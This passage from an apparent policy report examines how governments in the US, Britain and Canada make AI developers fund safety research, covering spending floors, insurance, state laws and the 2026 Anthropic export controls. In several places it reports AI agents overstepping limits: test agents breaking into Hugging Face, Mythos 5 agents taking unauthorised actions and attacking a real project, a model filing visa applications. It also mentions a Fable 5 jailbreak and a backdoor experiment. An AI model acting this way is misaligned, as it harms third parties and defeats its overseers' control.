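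Once the data exist, other countries can use them too. Lawyers at Bergeson & Campbell were surprised when the American agency ordered tests on one long-lasting fluorinated chemical, because the European agency had already published a summary of substantial data on it (quoted in National Law Review, *EPA Issues Fifth Test Order for a PFAS*).

### A floor on safety spending

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with many co-authors, urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Under this proposal, officials would not need to know which experiments to order. If a law required this minimum of every developer, none would fall far behind its rivals by complying.

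The strongest objection to a spending target is that companies can meet it by relabeling existing work. Suppose a developer spends 9 billion dollars a year on AI research, counts 1 billion of it as safety, and faces a floor of 3 billion. It could reach the floor by reclassifying 2 billion of existing work on false answers, security holes and customer complaints, without starting any new projects. It would not have to lie, because, as Trout observes, safety work is hard to separate from improvements in product quality. Officials could write a narrower definition that covered only research on, for example, deception and catastrophic misuse. But they would then have to rule on thousands of individual projects, and would still need access to information inside the company.

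A spending floor requires developers to fund safety research, but that research may not be useful. Requiring them to publish their findings would help, because outside researchers could then judge the work. Rivals would also learn from the findings, which is good for the public but is one reason companies underfund such research.

### Small models for outside researchers

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, would instead require developers to supply models for others to study. Within one to three months of releasing a frontier model, a company would have to publish an "analog" with between 0.5 and 5 per cent as many weights, trained on the same data and then taught to imitate the large model. Anyone could download it. Regulators could fine companies that refused or suspend their future releases, and AI safety institutes could audit compliance. Upadhyay and colleagues, who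 work at the AI company Martian, estimate that computing and hosting for an analog with 8 billion weights would cost about 93,000 dollars, or around 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model.

The proposal depends on findings from small models carrying over to large ones. In one experiment the proposal cites, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with half a billion weights, so that a certain input made it misbehave. They then found an adjustment to the model's internal activity that switched the behaviour off. When they translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights that had the same flaw, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100 per cent to under 5 per cent. In another experiment, adjustments found in models with 1 or 3 billion weights worked in a model with 8 billion.

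These results are encouraging, but the largest size gap they cover is eightfold, and an analog under the proposed law would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the model it stood for. The most serious objection is that, with a gap this large, the most worrying behaviour, such as skilled deception or real help with a weapon, may appear only in the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviour may be unique to frontier models and that research on such transfers is young. A regulator who treated an analog's good behaviour as evidence about the large model could therefore be falsely reassured.

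Outsiders can already study many open models. Upadhyay and colleagues count more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used versions of Meta's LLaMA models, which the company released by choice. An analog would add a view of the data and methods of a developer that keeps its weights secret. A reluctant developer could undermine this by training the analog carelessly or by removing awkward behaviour from it before release. The law would also leave open who pays the researchers.

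### Compulsory insurance

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, would use insurance to make developers jointly pay for safety research. His preferred law would apply to a few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure or attacks with biological weapons. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more in coverage. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects the ordinary market to fail much above $500 million, which would give developers a strong reason to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they did not, the government could force insurance companies to pool the risk, probably at higher prices.

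An insurer that covers every frontier developer benefits from a safety finding no matter which one uses it, so it has less reason to worry about rivals copying the result. Because the law would require every developer to stay insured, none could leave the pool and still use the research for free. Trout would also ban cover from "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. He expects that without the ban, the richest developers would insure themselves, which would satisfy the law but change very little.

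Trout's main precedent is the American nuclear industry. One of its insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on what the engineers find. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) adds that insurers in the 1970s expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. A government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000 years.

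Daniel Schwarcz, a legal scholar, and Josephine Wolff, a scholar of cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. AI changes quickly, past losses are a poor guide to future ones, and most of the experts work for the companies that want cover. Insurers may charge by a company's size and line of business, so a developer that did excellent safety research would pay about the same as one that did none. Trout replies that even crude premiums would discourage reckless expansion, and that insurers can refuse to cover companies without certain safeguards. He accepts that insurers may get a better return from paying for lawyers than for research. Some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. He therefore wants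 developers to be liable for catastrophes even if no one can prove fault.

Whether a mutual would fund research also depends on how much of the harm leads to claims against it. In the earlier example, the method costs 30 million dollars, is worth 1 million to each of six developers, and would spare the public 42 million in expected losses. If all of those losses became claims, the mutual and its owners would gain 48 million in total and would pay for the method. If only half did, they would gain 27 million and would not pay for it. They would break even if about 57 per cent of the losses became claims.

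The mutual could pay a far smaller share of the damage in the worst disasters. With 2 billion dollars of cover, it would pay a tenth of the damage from a 20 billion dollar catastrophe. The rest would fall on the developer that caused it and, if that company went bankrupt, on the victims and taxpayers. The other developers in the mutual would have little financial reason to pay for research to prevent that part of the damage.

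## Liberal market economies: the United States

American law does not require frontier developers to buy the catastrophe insurance that Trout proposes, and no statute sets a minimum for their spending on safety research. The companies that build the most capable models decide how much to study them, and charities and federal agencies fund some outside research. State governments can require the companies to publish plans and report accidents. The federal government showed that it had a much stronger power in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its Claude models. Congress had never passed a law on when officials could order an AI model withdrawn, or on what they could ask for in return.

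### Who pays

American companies don't have to report what they spend on safety research, so outsiders rely on what the companies choose to say. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it released its Fable 5 model, by moving people from other teams. It did not say how many there were before or after. The work was also for a product about to go on sale, and developers have commercial reasons to fund that kind of safety research anyway.

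In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI. It set up a team for this under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the safety researcher Jan Leike. The promise did not cover computing power OpenAI secured later. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be only 2.5 per cent of the total by mid-2026.

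The team produced research, including a widely read paper of December 2023 on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI offered 10 million dollars in grants to outsiders working on the same problem. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote on X that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members into other groups. Fortune reported the same month, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received the 20 per cent of computing power OpenAI had promised it and that managers had repeatedly turned down requests for much less. Nobody outside OpenAI could hold it to the promise, which it had made in a blog post and owed to no one in particular.

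Charities have been the main source of money for researchers outside the companies. The largest has been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to give out about 40 million dollars within five months. A year later Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that it would spend 175 to 185 billion dollars in 2026 on capital, mostly servers and data centres, or about 20 million dollars an hour. Alphabet's figure covers computing of every kind, from search to model training, and does not separate out safety experiments. Spending on this scale shows why a charity cannot simply buy its own training run to test whether a method works on the largest models.

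The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, could give on a larger scale. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth some 130 billion dollars. It committed 25 billion dollars, without a timetable, to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least 1 billion dollars over the following year across all its programmes. Both sums cover much more than safety research, because most of the Foundation's causes lie elsewhere and "resilience" includes helping society cope with AI as well as studying the models. The Foundation would also have a conflict of interest in funding research that suggested OpenAI should slow down, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares.

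The developers also have a business association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its AI Safety Fund started that October with just over $10 million, some of it from charities. German employer associations can pressure a member that takes on no apprentices, but the Forum has no comparable power over a member that contributes little.

Federal safety programmes are about the same size as the charitable ones. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, opened a 20-million-dollar programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with part of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started AI Quantified in 2024 to look for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do, since the armed forces want to know in advance when a system will fail.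 Congress allotted up to 10 million dollars for the 2024 fiscal year to the American AI safety institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In July 2025, by contrast, the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to buy AI for defence work. Any one of those contracts could be worth more than six times the NSF programme and the CAISI allotment together.

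CAISI does have access to unreleased models, which most universities lack. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI assess early versions of their models before release. Anthropic says it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. The companies agreed voluntarily, and the arrangement gives CAISI models to test but little money to invent new tests.

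### What the states can demand

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which are roughly risks of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over 1 billion dollars of damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to 1 million dollars for each violation.

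SB 53 requires developers to disclose information but does not require them to do research. It requires tests only to the extent that the developer's own plan promises them. A model trained with less computing power than the threshold needs no report, however capable it is.

SB 53 makes the promises in a large developer's published plan legally enforceable. If a developer put a pledge like OpenAI's 20 per cent in its plan today and then broke it, California could sue. But the developer could drop the pledge, as long as it published the new plan and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Companies will also make fewer promises in their plans because those promises are enforceable. The only part of the law aimed at increasing the supply of research is a group set up to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and the legislature left construction funding to later budgets.

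New York came closer to requiring safety research. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A performance-based rule like this can oblige a company to invent better safeguards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law, SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is stricter than SB 53 in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and in setting fines of up to 3 million dollars for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The fines are small for companies of this size, but an office with its own staff could in time become a regulator able to judge safety studies.

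The federal government may override both laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law, so lasting pre-emption needs Congress. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, summarises a White House proposal to pre-empt state AI laws without creating a new regulator. It was still only a proposal in July. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft called *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The same week, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews provision by provision. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing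 them, the United States would lose its only statutory duties written specifically for frontier developers.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Section 3(c) stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, pointed out that the same section set up something a licensing system would need, a government benchmark for measuring when a model has become dangerous. Lawyers writing in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, expected the courts to block any attempt to require permits without a statute.

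A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the next day for a law requiring independent testing of frontier models in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI research.

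On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called the directive the first use of export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

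Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, had prompted the letter by finding a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that every other model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

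If that is right, the withdrawal kept almost nothing from attackers. The result comes from the company with the most to gain from it, but others could check it by giving the same request to models already on sale. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government published no evidence of its own.

Commerce's legal authority was uncertain. It used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for some export, without first proposing a rule and inviting comments. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Rozenshtein thought this gave the order at least a plausible basis, though he doubted that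 using a model over the internet is an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more sceptical. Users of Fable 5 get answers to their questions but never see the weights or the source code. Under the regulations, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as releasing its source code, even though a determined engineer could reconstruct something like the code from the program. By the same reasoning, an answer from a model should not count as a release of the model just because a foreign company could copy it by asking millions of questions. One affected firm, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a court with little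 to decide.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also led to more refusals of harmless requests from programmers.

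Anthropic went further in its own account of the settlement, promising dedicated teams to work on the government's priorities and "a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research". No American statute requires this much of a developer. Like OpenAI's promise in 2023, Anthropic's has no amount or deadline, but Anthropic has much more reason to keep it because the official on the other side of the settlement can switch off its best product.

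That is about as close as the United States has come to requiring safety research, and it happened by accident. The government had some legal authority and a sanction far worse than complying, but it had not settled what it wanted to find out. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government relied on emergency export controls and private pressure because it had no standard way to evaluate a model's security risks and no proportionate remedy. The new classifier addressed one technique that one company had reported. An agency with a research programme might have asked why the old safeguards missed it and whether other developers' safeguards would miss it too.

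The episode may also make companies less willing to share what they find. Amazon's report was the kind officials would want, and it led to a global shutdown of a company in which Amazon had invested. The next firm that finds a way round a partner's safeguards has a reason to tell the partner but not the government. Hall and Soskice expected firms to withhold information from a powerful state for this sort of reason.

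Officials would be easier to trust if they had a published standard. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that in February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that nobody could tell whether the June order had anything to do with that dispute, because Commerce had acted without formal tests or agreed thresholds. It calls the result the worst version of a licensing system.

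In a liberal market economy, the government is supposed to set general rules and let companies and courts apply them. In June the US government instead bargained in private with one company over one product, as a ministry in a developmental state might, though some scholars argue that American security agencies have always worked partly this way. Unlike South Korea's industrial ministries, the Commerce Department had no long relationship with the firm and no staff who had spent years learning its business.

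### Voluntary, after June

OpenAI learned from this quickly. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public, but on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off the market, it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The wider release came in July, after the administration had approved it. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only.

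Officials settled the framework in early August, when they met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), but they did not publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) still could not say which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release anything about it.

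If officials published the exact hacking tasks they use to judge a model, developers could train their models to pass and attackers would learn what the government considers dangerous. But if the whole framework were secret, university researchers could not improve the tests because they would not know what the tests measure, and small developers could not prepare to meet the standard. Officials could publish the method and the thresholds and keep the individual tasks secret.

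The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is at least public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Duball describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and "robust internal controls" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) read the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

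The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones the companies accepted that month. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

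The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor normally checks whether a company does what its standard requires. If each company writes its own standard, an auditor can find that a developer ignored its rules but has little basis for objecting that the rules are too weak. The published commitments also don't require new research, though a company could include some in its roadmap.

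Meanwhile, the administration's AI task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has tended to react to events. Its first "action" in October followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

| Lever, December 2026 | Research | Tests | Disclosure | Cost of refusing |
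|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Only those the developer's own plan promises | Public plan and model reports; incidents reported to the state | Up to 1 million dollars a violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No | Much as in California | Much as in California, with incidents reported in 72 hours | Up to 1 million dollars, then up to 3 million |
| Early-access framework | No | By the government, on models the developer hands over | To officials only | None on paper, but developers remember June |
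| Export controls | Only what officials can bargain for | Only what officials can bargain for | To officials, as a term of lifting the controls | Loss of all foreign users, and in June of all users |
| White House Accord | No | Audits of the developer's own controls | A roadmap for safety controls | Embarrassment |

### Talking to rivals

Developers could work around some of these weaknesses by acting together, as firms in a coordinated market economy would, but American antitrust law makes them wary of doing so. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and customers harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses.

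On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports their argument that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace of AI development. The subscribers have to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors cannot sustain such a suit without facts suggesting that they agreed. Chief executives who each say that AI is moving too fast may just have read the same evidence. But even a weak case costs money to defend, which gives company lawyers a reason to tell chief executives to stop talking about pace in public.

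Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both have a point, because the legal risk depends on what the companies want to agree on. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress later widened, requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harms. Firms that notify the government of a venture are liable only for actual damages, not the triple damages usual in antitrust cases. Under that act, six developers could probably share the cost of a $30 million safety method with little legal risk. They could also agree on a way of describing problems, as Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began to do after June. Their draft scores techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards by how much they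 add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work for, how little effort they take and how easy they are to find.

An agreement to train smaller models or delay releases, however, limits what customers can buy, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Yet in Gan's model of competing laboratories, a joint limit on research into stronger models reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than a large rise in safety spending did. If the model is even roughly right, American law is most permissive toward the kind of cooperation that would reduce that risk least.

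The cases that probably worry lawyers most fall between these two. Rivals might show one another unreleased test results, for example, or agree on a level of danger at which none of them will release a model. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but said they would welcome guidance from regulators.

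Officials can write guidance quickly and revise it, and it would not protect a company that used a safety meeting to fix prices. But guidance binds only the agencies that issue it. Subscribers like those who sued in September could still sue, and a judge would not have to follow the guidance. An exemption from Congress could stop such suits, but legislators would have to define in advance which conversations count as safety, and companies would have a strong incentive to label other conversations as safety too.

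### Courts and shareholders

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a break-in that July at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability carried out the attack. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

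In a lawsuit like this, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath, so California may learn what OpenAI's engineers knew about the agents before July. But documents will not help with questions that nobody at OpenAI had studied, which may include how groups of agents behave when they detect no monitoring. A judge could order the company to change its practices, but judges are usually reluctant to design a research programme.

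A settlement could do more, since the parties can agree to things a court would not impose. When American states settled with the tobacco companies in 1998, the companies paid for a new foundation to study and prevent youth smoking. They also had to shut down the Council for Tobacco Research, an industry body that had spent decades casting doubt on the dangers of cigarettes. A similar AI settlement could make a developer pay for research it did not control. But the tobacco deal came after more than 40 states had sued with decades of deaths as evidence, while California has only one incident.

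States also have some power over OpenAI that they lack over its rivals, because a charity controls it. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. They obtained commitments that directors would consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety, and that a safety committee could halt the release of a model. This was an inexpensive and effective use of old law, but it did not oblige anyone to fund the experiments the committee would need to decide when to halt a release.

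Anthropic faced new demands when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) put the sale at about 81 billion dollars and the company's value at the end of the first day at roughly 1.75 trillion. A listed company must tell investors about risks that could affect their money, and it commits fraud if it lies about them. If Anthropic knew of a serious flaw in a model's behaviour, keeping quiet would now be much riskier. But the company does not have to look for flaws, and the disclosure duty, like the American rules on new chemicals, may discourage it from looking. Accounting rules require it to report its total spending on research and development, but not how much of that goes to safety.

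The stock market also puts pressure on safety research. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week and stood about 45 per cent above it by 4 December. Computing power used for safety experiments earns nothing that quarter, so managers will have to defend it to the kind of investors Hall and Soskice described, who can sell their shares in an afternoon. The listing could also bring money to safety research, because Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth and can now sell shares to do so. They have not said how much would go to safety research.

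Shareholders who want more safety research can propose a vote asking the company for a report, but such votes are usually only advisory. Anthropic's shareholders also have an unusual legal right because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over that balance if together they own 2 per cent of the shares or 2 million dollars' worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, about 24,000 Anthropic shares would meet that threshold. Winning is harder, because Delaware law protects directors whose decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest and not wholly unreasonable. A board that had read a proposal for a safety project, discussed it and turned it down would probably be protected.

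## Liberal market economies: Britain and Canada

Hall and Soskice put Britain and Canada in the same group as the United States, but neither country has left AI safety research to companies and donors as America mostly has. Each set up a public institute with money to fund outside researchers. *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, a 2024 comparison by the finance think tank OMFIF, puts the first budgets at US$10 million for the American institute, £100 million for the British one and C$50 million (about US$36 million) for the Canadian one. The Canadian money had to last five years, so it came to roughly US$7 million a year for a country with about an eighth of America's population.

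### Why the state pays

Public funding fits a liberal economy, since Wood counted money for basic research as a market-incentive policy. America makes little use of this tool, most likely because it has the developers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that American and Chinese firms build most of the most advanced models. Britain therefore has few domestic companies to leave the research to, and its laws cannot require foreign ones to do it. Google DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, is based in London, but it belongs to Alphabet, an American company.

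The money behind the largest AI safety charities also comes from American technology fortunes. Britain and Canada each had a quick way to spend public money. In Britain, power is concentrated in the cabinet. This made firms wary of government schemes, but it also let Rishi Sunak's government put 100 million pounds into an AI taskforce in 2023 and turn it into an institute within months. Canada already had CIFAR, a non-profit research organisation that has helped run the national AI strategy since 2017. Two countries are too few to show which of these reasons mattered most.

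*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding paper, gives the British government's reasons for creating it. The government argued that developers might do safety research, but to no common standard, and that only governments had the secret knowledge needed for tests that touch on national security.

### Testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute, renamed in 2025, has 66 million pounds a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over 1.5 billion pounds. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the Treasury announced another 120 million pounds in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*. Spread over three years, that would raise the institute's yearly budget by about 60 per cent.

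The institute has no legal powers. It began as a directorate of the science ministry, and no Act of Parliament created it, so ministers could close it without a vote. Developers that cooperate give the institute a model before release. Its staff try to get past the model's safeguards and measure what it can do, then report their findings to the developer and suggest fixes. The developer decides whether to make them. The institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

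If a developer declines, the institute has to wait until the model goes on sale and then test it much as a customer would. Developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 to submit new models, but in 2024 the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to get some of them, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The committee wanted the next government to name the companies that refused, but ministers have been reluctant to do so. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the early access that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no running commentary on which models it tests. Secrecy may make companies more willing to hand over models, but it also removes the only penalty for refusing, which is being named.

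A developer can also cooperate with testing and then ignore the results. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the exchange, in which the minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models. The release was not necessarily reckless, since testers find some way round the safeguards of nearly every model, and Anthropic may have fixed the worst ones first. But Britain could not have stopped the launch. British users did lose access to both models that month, but because the US government ordered it.

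The institute's best argument for voluntary access is the research that this access has made possible. In late July it ran 122 cybersecurity tests on agents built from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and recorded 19 unauthorised actions, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Some reached real systems outside the test. The institute was partly to blame because it had left internet access on, though it found no resulting harm. It then replayed one scenario, in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), its researchers found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though the model often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. Repeating the developer's own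 tests would not have revealed this, and the institute was able to discover it without a statute requiring access.

### The Alignment Project

The institute also funds outside research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund started with 15 million pounds, and its first backers included the Canadian institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud computing arm and Anthropic. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares the government's fund with the smaller sum of roughly 12 million dollars that Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest donor, had put into technical work on alignment and oversight the year before. Open Philanthropy also pays most of Transformer's costs.

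Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the two questions set by the call for proposals: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it tries to, and how to design systems that do not try. Researchers from any relevant discipline could apply for up to £1 million. Winners could also get advice from the institute's scientists and computing time from a pool of up to £5 million in cloud credits. Private investors offered venture capital for ideas that might become businesses.

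In February 2026 the UK government announced the first grants from a fund for AI safety research in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund had grown to more than 27 million pounds, including 5.6 million from OpenAI, and was backing some 60 projects in eight countries. If all the money went to grants, the average project received about 450,000 pounds, and OpenAI's contribution paid for about a dozen projects.

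OpenAI said that its money would not affect the choice of projects, which the institute oversees, and would only fund more of the approved teams (Particle summarised the terms). The timing supports this for the first round, since the institute had written its two questions months before OpenAI joined. But Anthropic and Amazon were involved from the start, and the project's expert advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, a director of OpenAI. There is no sign that any of these companies steered money away from awkward subjects. They had little reason to, because they also want both questions answered. A fund for research on how often developers overrule their own safety staff would probably find it harder to raise money from developers.

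The computing credits also limit the agenda, because they do not include access to the secret weights of the largest models. Applicants will therefore tend to propose work they can finish without a developer's help.

The fund also illustrates the free-rider problem in the earlier example of six imaginary developers, because every developer can use what the 60 teams publish. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped to pay, but the government's list of supporters does not include Google, Meta or xAI. Google DeepMind contributes in kind through a separate research agreement with the institute. Public money made the arrangement possible because it meant the project would go ahead whichever developers stayed out.

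It is unclear whether there will be a second round of funding. In February the government promised one for that summer, but according to the fund's website, the institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute expects to offer other academic grants, and the extra money from the Treasury may pay for some of them. For a researcher who moved into the field hoping for a second grant, the government's press release proved not much more reliable than OpenAI's 2023 blog post.

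### Safeguarded AI

Britain's largest single safety programme may be one that needs no permission from AI developers. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder that Britain modelled loosely on DARPA, announced 59 million pounds for the programme, Safeguarded AI. It is based on the assumption that nobody can look inside a powerful AI system and be sure of it, so engineers should put a checker between the system and the world.

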